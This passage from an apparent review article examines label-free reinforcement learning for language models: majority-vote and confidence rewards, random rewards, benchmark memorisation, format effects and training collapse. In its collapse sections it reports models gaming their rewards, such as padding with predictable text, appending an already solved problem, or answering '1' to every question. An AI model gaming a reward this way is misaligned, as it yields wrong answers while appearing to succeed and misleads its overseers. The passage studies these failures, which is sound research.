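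A wrong label also had little effect on its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient produced less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small step using the whole batch's update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of 76 questions with wrong majorities.

The cancellation follows from how vectors add. Unrelated errors from B questions grow in total like √B, as in a random walk, while a shared signal grows like B. Let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels, ρ_e the average cosine between the errors on different questions, and ρ_g the average cosine between their true-answer gradients. *Misdirection* is the length of the part of the update that points sideways, relative to the true-answer update. If errors and true gradients are equally large on each question,

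misdirection² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g)

For Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_g was about 0.022 on questions with correct majorities. The errors had average cosines of 0.0004 or less, no higher than random rewards typically produced. With half the labels wrong and ρ_g at 0.022, the formula gives:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors as closely aligned as the true gradients |
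|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

The theory fits large, varied question sets better than the AIME result that prompted the puzzle. AIME has 30 problems, and in the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the shared part of the gradient became larger than the question-specific part only at 37 to 66 questions. TTRL also made 80 passes through the AIME problems, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when training returns to the same questions. Even when each step used new questions, errors over nine steps accumulated slightly faster than in a random walk.

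The main comparison also leaves out questions on which every attempt was wrong, like the five-attempt example, because true answers produce no gradient there. When the researchers included all 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the true-answer update. By Pythagoras's theorem, its component in the true-answer direction must have grown from about 1.06 to 1.44 times that length.

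This means that questions with no correct attempts pushed the model, on balance, in the same direction as true answers to other questions did. That shared push cannot have come from correct solutions, so it probably came from a general habit, perhaps one as simple as ending with a readable answer. The figures describe one batch at the start of training, but they are the most direct evidence that a wrong majority can be useful.

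### Equal error rates, different errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted true rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. In one version, they reversed the rewards of randomly chosen attempts. In another, they reversed about as many, but always for the longest correct attempts and the shortest wrong ones, which pushes the model towards short answers on every question. They also compared the majority vote with other rewards that need no true answers.

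| Reward | Attempts with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, about 10% reversed at random | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| True rewards, about 10% reversed by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| True rewards, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, about 20% reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
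| Separate reward model trained on preferences | not defined | 0.982 |
| Model's confidence in each attempt | not defined | 0.902 |
| Length of the attempt | not defined | −0.415 |

Reversing about 20% of rewards left reward accuracy at 80% whether the reversals were random or based on length, but the update lost most of its original direction only when they were based on length. Random reversals multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction reversed, so here they reduced its size to about 60% without changing its direction. When about 31% of rewards were reversed based on length, the corrected cosine with the true update fell to −0.129, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

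The controlled reversals are stronger evidence than the comparison with confidence and reward models. The majority vote made the fewest errors of the three voting methods, which could partly explain its high cosine. The reward model's shortfall was also small. After the researchers corrected for response length, the confidence reward scored 0.969 on this model, but only 0.79 and 0.76 on the two Llama models.

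Errors that start out unrelated can become shared during training. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several models with rewards based on the models' own outputs. As accuracy collapsed, the models began to give the same final answer across whole batches. When every question in a batch makes that same answer more likely, the errors add up, and a larger batch cannot cancel them.

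### Training on wrong majorities alone

He et al. tested an extreme case. They sampled 64 answers to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. They then trained the model on these 32 problems, with a new vote among eight attempts at each step. The vote gave the correct answer to one or two problems at a few early steps, and to none after step 100.

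Accuracy on other benchmarks still rose, by at most about 2 points on AIME 2024 and 5 on AMC 2023, judging by the scale of the plots. The AIME gain is about 20 more correct attempts out of 960, which could be partly noise. The AMC gain is less likely to be noise. It is more certain that 200 steps of training on almost entirely wrong labels did not visibly lower accuracy on other benchmarks.

A shared habit could explain this, but lucky hits and cancellation alone cannot. Reward accuracy on these problems started below 60%, because more than 40% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, and it fell further as the wrong answers became more common. That is too low for lucky hits to account for the result, and there were almost no correct labels to supply the signal that cancellation needs. In the gradient measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote gradients from questions with wrong majorities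 had an average cosine of 0.009, more than ten times the figure for random rewards, so they had something in common even though their labels were wrong.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six MATH-500 problems, rewarding confidence rather than agreement. The most confident attempt at each problem was usually wrong, but the model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. The transfer is real, but these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to change from wrong to right.

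### How single attempts pass the initial vote

Transfer of this kind can explain how TTRL's average accuracy rose above the initial maj@n. On problem B from the three-problem test, the correct answer has a probability of 0.20 and the leading wrong answer 0.35. Suppose training on other problems strengthens a habit such as checking each step, and this doubles the weight of the correct answer before the wrong one becomes too likely to overtake. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.29. The next vote will usually favour the correct answer, and further training then raises single-attempt accuracy on a problem that the initial vote got wrong.

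Wilson and colleagues observed such reversals on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 (19.7%) had a correct majority. When the researchers compared two sets of samples from the same trained model, only 7.3% of wrong majorities turned correct. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong after training. The model had not trained on these problems, except perhaps three close matches, so its votes on them cannot have caused the change.

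Transfer can also do harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes *negative interference*, in which training on one problem lowers performance on another. The model improves overall only if the shared changes help more often than they hurt, which depends on the model and the questions.

A model can do better than its initial majority vote in this way without gaining a new ability. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, after ten steps of majority-vote training, 64 attempts included at least one correct answer on about 86% of problems, but the majority was correct on only about 54%. So on roughly a third of the problems, as on problem B, the model produced a correct answer but the majority was wrong. Training with true answers also led to at least one correct answer on about 86% of problems. The most likely explanation is that training made the model apply a general habit it already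 had more consistently, which made the correct answer win some of the closer votes. None of these experiments shows a model learning to solve a problem like C.

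## How much of the gain is answer format, length or memorised test questions

The general habit of finishing an answer could raise scores on many questions at once. Zuo and colleagues cut off most models' responses at 3,072 tokens. An attempt that reaches the limit before stating an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning.

### Long answers to easy questions

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. They attributed the smaller gains on harder problems to the model's lack of prior knowledge, but the response lengths suggest another explanation. The last two columns below are estimates from the published figures.

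| Level | Accuracy (%) | Mean length (tokens) | Attempts cut off before training | Accuracy of finished attempts before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2 | 2,339 → 624 | 70% | 87% |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | 2,125 → 614 | 61% | 86% |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | 2,121 → 672 | 60% | 92% |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | 1,775 → 784 | 43% | 57% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2 | 1,751 → 985 | 37% | 35% |

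The untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, and its longest responses were to the easiest problems. A failure to stop writing would produce that pattern, but weak reasoning would not.

The estimates assume that each untrained attempt either finished at the trained model's average length or ran to the limit and scored zero. On level 1, the share cut off is (2,339 − 624) / (3,072 − 624), or 70%, so about 87% of the remaining attempts must have been right. On every level, the attempts that finished before training were about as accurate as all attempts after training, or more accurate. Learning to stop could therefore account for nearly the whole gain. Its true share of the gain is probably smaller, because some overlong attempts may have stated an answer before the limit, and the attempts that finished were probably on easier problems.

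Changing the token limit can have an effect this large without any training. Zuo and colleagues quote another group's scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning. With the same weights, raising the limit from about 3,000 to about 8,000 tokens increased its score from 52.2% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 2.5% to 20.0% on AIME 2024.

### Prompts that lower the starting score

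The prompt also affects the score, because a grading program has to find the answer, usually inside a LaTeX box. Instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each question, but base models have had little or no training with it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with greedy decoding in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. It scored 72.2% without the official template and 50.6% with it. The template changed the instruction-tuned version's score by less than two points.

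Before TTRL, this model scores 72.2% with one greedy attempt and no template. Measured from that baseline, its gain from TTRL would be about 11 points instead of 37. The higher baseline also weakens the claim that TTRL beat the initial majority vote, because that vote, over 64 attempts, scored only 66.4%. Unfinished or badly formatted attempts probably lowered the vote's score, which would explain part of TTRL's margin over it. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different settings.

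Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models reported low baseline scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a standardised evaluation. They listed prompts, answer parsing, sampling temperature and token limits as likely causes of the low baselines. Many of their reference scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which had already found that many reported gains did not hold up under careful re-evaluation.

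Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, so a better evaluation might have raised their scores too. The increase would probably be smaller than for the untrained models, because a trained model has already adapted to its test format, much as the instruction-tuned Qwen model has adapted to its template.

### Training on random and incorrect rewards

If much of the gain comes from habits like these, a reward may not need to identify correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems, varying only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gains after 300 steps.

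| Reward | Attempts that earn 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Correct attempts | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Attempts matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Attempts matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each attempt with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Attempts with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Training on the majority vote beat training on a random reward by only 5.7 points. For this model and benchmark, a reward with no information about the answers produced about four fifths of the gain that majority-vote training did. The random-reward model finished at about 71%, close to the 72.2% that the untrained model reaches without the chat template.

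Results differed in other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only with true answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. They advised researchers to test new rewards on several model families.

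Random rewards should cancel out on average, because GRPO pushes a token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues traced the net effect to *clipping*, which limits how far one update can usefully move a probability. The limit is typically 20% above or below the token's old probability. Once the probability leaves that range, only pushes back towards it still count.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping can correct it in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the top of the band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can correct it upward but never downward. Random rewards therefore tend to sharpen the model by making likely tokens more likely, even though they carry no information about which answer is right.

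When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, performance no longer improved reliably, although it still rose or fell by chance in single runs. The later ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the main explanation for the improvement.

Clipping can only amplify what a model already does, so the result depends on the model's existing behaviour. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, even though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half the measured gain.

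Shao and colleagues also produced much of the effect with a prompt. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, whose code hurt its accuracy more than it helped. Nearly all of that model's gain from training came from problems on which it stopped writing code. Code cannot explain the whole effect, though. When the researchers withheld the reward from any attempt containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-answer reward still helped it as much as before on MATH-500.

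### Memorised benchmark questions

Wu and colleagues argue that these gains come from models recalling memorised test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each benchmark question, measured how often greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word, and checked whether the continuation contained the right answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
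| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained the older questions, which include three of the four benchmarks in the main TTRL results.

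Qwen's ability to restore the missing half of a question is weaker evidence that it remembers the answer. After restoring the text, it often wrote out a coherent solution, so it may have recalled the question and then solved it.

To test rewards on new material, Wu and colleagues generated *RandomCalculation*, a set of arithmetic expressions built from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers often had many decimal places, so exact matches were too rare to learn from. With a the model's answer, b the true one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the accurate reward was instead

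r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

With this reward, performance rose steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding common wrong answers helped little or not at all, and a reward that favoured wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains why random rewards work on Qwen.

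The experiment shows that the gains from random rewards don't carry over to every kind of mathematics, but its clean problems also differ in ways other than contamination. Long arithmetic leaves less room for habits such as choosing a better method. Wu and colleagues also found that typical token probabilities were lower there, so clipping would have less effect even on a model that had memorised nothing. They did not test an ordinary majority-vote reward, so the experiment does not directly show whether TTRL would work on clean problems.

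### Later work on random rewards

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and incorrect rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random-reward training with clipping mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, adds model strength as another possible cause. It also cites findings that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that gains appear outside the Qwen family. The review treats the question as open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

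Memorised training questions cannot easily explain the results of a more recent experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 for 500 steps with rewards set by coin toss and strings of random tokens in place of the questions. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

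This training included no questions to recall, and its rewards carried no information, so the instruction must have prompted useful behaviour that the updates then reinforced. Following the requested format is an obvious candidate. The result also means that gains from random rewards are not unique to Qwen.

### Separating format from reasoning inside a model

Grading the same solutions in two ways can separate gains in format from gains in correctness. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for putting a correct answer inside a required marker. Strict grading required both the correct answer and the marker, while lenient grading accepted a correct answer in any form. The reward was based on true answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on majority votes.

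They also looked for the change inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training mostly strengthened features for line breaks, new steps, arithmetic operators and LaTeX symbols, and about 86% of this change came in the first 50 training steps. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity, a technique called steering.

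| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers with the marker | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 9.2% | 27.5% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% | 30.8% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while the rise in lenient accuracy was well within the margin of error. Steering reproduced the whole pattern without any training. Format also seems to explain much of the transfer between benchmarks. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only 3. A similar effect could explain part of TTRL's transfer from one mathematics test to another.

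After another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a set of format features hardly changed it. Adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model as a fixed adjustment recovered only a small part of the gain from training.

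Du and colleagues tested whether the newly solved problems had been out of reach before training. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of the 29 within 64 samples. Its average success rate on single attempts was 23.5%, so a typical problem in the group was like problem B, not problem C. But GSM8K is an easy benchmark for this model, and harder tests could give a different result.

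Examples in the prompt can also replace some of the training. On GSM8K, a few worked examples raised a model's score from 39.6% to 74.8% without reinforcement learning, nearly the 76.0% it reached after training. On MATH-500, which is harder, training raised the score from 36.0% to 61.4%. Worked examples raised it to 45.2%, about a third of that gain.

### Training 100,000 parameters

If label-free training mainly brings out existing behaviour, a very small change to the model might be enough. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trained only one added bias vector in each of its 28 layers. Each vector shifts its layer's output by the same amount whatever the input. The vectors have 3,584 numbers each and 100,352 in total, about 76,000 times fewer than are trained in full training. The reward was TTRL's majority vote, and the model was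 trained and tested on the same questions.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single greedy answer | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Untrained, majority vote | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Biases only, majority-vote reward | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Biases only, true answers | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| All weights, majority-vote reward | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| All weights, true answers | 87.9% | 85.1% |

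For Qwen2.5-7B, a constant shift in each layer achieved almost the same accuracy as majority-vote training of all 7.6 billion parameters. Both scored only a few points above the untrained model's majority vote. The untrained model's score was also low compared with the roughly 67% that Wu and colleagues measured for it without a chat template. Majority-vote training therefore seems to have mostly made the model use abilities it already had. Only full training on true answers raised accuracy much further, and some of that extra gain may be memorisation, because those were the answers to the test questions.

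The small number of parameters does not rule out memorisation, because a hundred thousand numbers are more than enough to store the short answers to 500 questions. Better evidence against it is that the same biases, without further training, raised Qwen2.5-7B from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other problems in the MATH dataset. The biases therefore encode something general, though it could still be a matter of format. These problems come from the same public dataset, so the result does not rule out contamination from pre-training either.

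A small change can also be more than superficial, since a shift in an early layer can alter all the computation after it. The choice of parameters also mattered. When Vakada and colleagues instead trained a low-rank adapter with the same number of parameters, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 69.3%.

They also audited their gains on images and audio. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, part of the gain came from answers that the grading program could now read. On an audio test, questions about counting speech sounds made up 15% of the set but accounted for about two thirds of the gain. On MathVista, a visual mathematics test, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about age differences. Majority voting seems to have reinforced a wrong answer there.

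### Gains that are harder to explain away

TTRL's gains on Llama models are harder to attribute to these causes. Zuo and colleagues reported increases on MATH-500 of 15.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 17.7 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Memorisation is unlikely to explain them, because Llama-3.1-8B could complete so few of the questions. Wu and colleagues also found that the chat template changed the instruction-tuned version's score by less than five points. Shao and colleagues mostly saw no such gains in their TTRL runs, but those runs lasted only 100 steps. Lin and colleagues' gain on the 3B model was about half the size of Zuo and colleagues', so the effect seems real but smaller than first reported. Unfinished answers could still account for some of it.

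DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which was already trained in long reasoning, gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, more than ten times the usual limit. Truncation and unfamiliar formatting should matter much less for such a model. But AIME 2024 is older than the model, so this result does not rule out memorisation. On MATH-500, where the model started at 89.6%, it gained only 1.3 points.

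The cleanest test would use problems newer than the model's training data, but there is little evidence of this kind. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of all the models Shao and colleagues used, rewards based on the true answers clearly outperformed all others. The other rewards, including the majority vote, changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one of the 30 problems. These runs used fixed pseudo-labels and separate training questions, so TTRL, which trains on the exam questions themselves, might do better. Lin and colleagues' results imply that Qwen3-4B learned to solve about five AIME 2025 problems with TTRL. But Qwen3 came out after that exam, so it may already have seen the problems, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorised benchmarks in the Qwen3 family too.

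## Why long training on self-made rewards collapses

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark of 30 to 500 questions. When the training set has thousands of questions, accuracy usually rises at first and then falls, sometimes almost to zero, while the model's own reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *collapse*. It occurs with majority voting and other *intrinsic rewards*, which depend only on a model's own outputs or confidence.

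### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A majority vote needs short final answers that a program can compare. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded the model's confidence instead, which can also be measured on long free-form responses. At each position t in a response, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p_t(v). For a response of T tokens, the reward is the average entropy of these probabilities, with a minus sign:

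r = −(1/T) · Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v)

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of minimising entropy in language models after pre-training. They also used a trajectory-level version, which counts only the tokens y_t that the model actually wrote:

r = (1/T) · Σ_t log p_t(y_t)

This is the average log-probability that He and colleagues used in their experiment on 25 single problems.

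Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed INTUITOR, which rewards *self-certainty*. This measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution U, in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely:

r = (1/T) · Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T·V)) · Σ_t Σ_v log(V · p_t(v))

The correct answer does not appear in any of these formulas, so a model can raise each reward without answering better. For example, adding predictable text lowers the average entropy. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model adds 300 repetitive tokens with an average entropy of 0.01. The overall average falls to 0.13, although the answer is the same.

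Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, one with probability 0.97 and three with 0.01 each. Changing these probabilities to 0.997 and 0.001 hardly affects what the model writes, but it raises self-certainty from 2.1 to 3.8. Self-certainty has no upper limit, unlike the entropy reward, which cannot exceed zero.

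Zhao and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit the self-certainty reward when a frozen copy of the base model did the scoring. Around step 100, the model began appending a second, already solved problem to its answers. Its responses suddenly became longer and its accuracy collapsed. In the same experiment, training remained stable when the model scored responses with its current weights.

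Confidence rewards can work well in shorter runs. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems using self-certainty, a confidence reward, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Rewards based on either majority votes or true answers raised it to 63.6%. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards slightly lowered it.

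Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The untrained model averaged 50.2% over five benchmarks. Training raised this to 57.7% with the entropy reward, 55.9% with majority votes and 55.5% with self-certainty. But rewarding only correct formatting raised it to 52.8%, as did random rewards. The model trained on the test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, the entropy reward added only half a point, slightly less than the format reward.

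Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of the rewards in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on questions separate from the six benchmarks they tested it on. Its average score rose from 33.2% to 38.1% with majority votes, nearly the 38.3% it reached with true answers, but only to 35.7% with entropy and 34.8% with self-certainty. The best reward therefore seems to depend on the model and the training questions.

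Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that their method could fail catastrophically if a model is confidently wrong. They also found that a model's confidence in the last part of a response predicted accuracy much better than its confidence in the first part, and that confidence in the final answer alone predicted accuracy poorly.

### A model that gave one answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (May 2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues reported an early and clear example of collapse under majority voting. They used the same reward as TTRL but trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger question sets and tested it on other questions. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 attempts at each. Their algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the other attempts.

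They trained the model separately on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 older AIME problems and 17,398 problems from DAPO, a harder collection. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With each training set, average accuracy peaked at about double the base model's, and early progress was close to that of training on true answers. With the MATH and AIME training sets, the peaks also matched those of training on true answers, within statistical uncertainty.

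On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy reached by training with true answers, and then fell. One pass through the problems takes about 1,090 steps, so overfitting to repeated questions cannot explain the decline, which began before the model had seen any problem twice. On the MATH problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

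As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the model's divergence from the base model both rose abruptly. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with a few incoherent tokens and the answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy earns the highest possible reward, because all its attempts at a question agree.

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues does not predict this outcome, because it assumes that each question keeps its own initial majority answer. The model earns the full reward whether it gives each question its own majority answer or gives every question the same answer, but a single answer is probably easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, training on a vote that 1 wins can make 1 more likely on other questions, where it may then win too.

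Another experiment by Shafayat and colleagues supports this explanation. They computed all the majority answers once, from the untrained model, and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. We would expect this if the problem is a drift towards one answer, because a single answer cannot match thousands of different labels. Freezing the scorer had the opposite effect in the self-certainty experiment, probably because a frozen scorer still rewards new kinds of text, while only one answer matches a fixed label. Wilson and colleagues found that fresh votes gave better updates than old ones over the first 20 steps, so updating the labels may help early in training and do harm later.

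Stopping early also avoids the collapse. Accuracy on the different test sets peaked at nearly the same step, and a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find that step. This requires little labelling, but the method then needs some true answers.

### Five rewards and four training settings

To test whether collapse was simply a result of poor settings, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems with five intrinsic rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and the probability of the whole response. By default, each step used 64 questions and eight attempts per question. They varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, one at a time.

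Training on majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. Performance declined with every reward tested under nearly all settings. Even under the most stable settings, training collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps, which is nearly four passes through the problems at the default batch size.

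Changing the settings mainly affected when the collapse happened. For majority voting, temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the labels unstable early, while 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak. A temperature of 1.0 was the best compromise. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

Mini-batch size had the largest effect. With mini-batches of 64, the model made one update per batch of new attempts. With mini-batches of one, it made many updates per batch, so most updates used attempts and rewards from an earlier version of the model, and it collapsed within 20 steps. In an extreme run, He and colleagues sampled attempts at 1,024 questions once and made 1,024 updates from them. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

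Voting over more attempts per question also sped up the collapse, even though it gives steadier labels. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with four or eight lasted the whole first pass. He et al. suggest that a larger vote strengthens the push towards the majority answer.

The rewards also failed in different ways:

| Reward | A way to raise it without better answers | What happened in training |
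|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Give the same answer in every attempt | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Make unlikely tokens even less likely | Gradual decline, after small gains |
| Token entropy | Add predictable text | Repetitive, padded responses |
| Trajectory entropy | Add predictable text | Repetitive, padded responses |
| Probability of the whole response | Write less | Very short responses |

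The probability of a response shrinks with every added token, so using it as the reward favors short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer.

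Self-certainty was the most stable of the confidence rewards. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of attempts had little effect on it, and it did not collapse in the first pass. But it also improved the model less, so it may have been stable partly because it changed the model less.

He et al. became more definite in their interpretation over time. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they suggest that the pattern "may reflect a fundamental limitation". In the conclusion of a March 2026 version, they state that collapse is not an engineering problem and that all the methods eventually fail. The experiments are strong evidence that collapse can't be fixed simply by adjusting these four settings. They do not rule out other fixes, such as the fixed labels that Shafayat et al. tested or changes to the voting rule, and most of the runs used a single small model.

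### Why small question sets are more stable

TTRL usually trains on far fewer questions. To measure the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

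The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds. All three runs on 512 problems collapsed, and none of those on 32 did. The threshold may differ for other models.

They suggest that a small training set leads to local overfitting, where the model becomes more certain about particular questions without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the KL divergence from the base model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

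Shafayat and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. With a small set of questions, the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given question, and training stops changing it. This would also explain the smaller drift. With a large set, new questions keep producing disagreement, and each update pushes the model further towards consistency. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1, as the mechanism predicts.

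If this is right, how much the model's answers to the questions still disagree matters more than the number of questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, for three passes. That is about as many steps as one pass through the full set, but accuracy did not collapse. The majority-vote reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, so little was left to learn from. The model performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers.

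Selecting the easy problems did not require those answers, because choosing the problems on which the largest share of attempts agreed worked about equally well. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on the same problems. Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training could still cause collapse.

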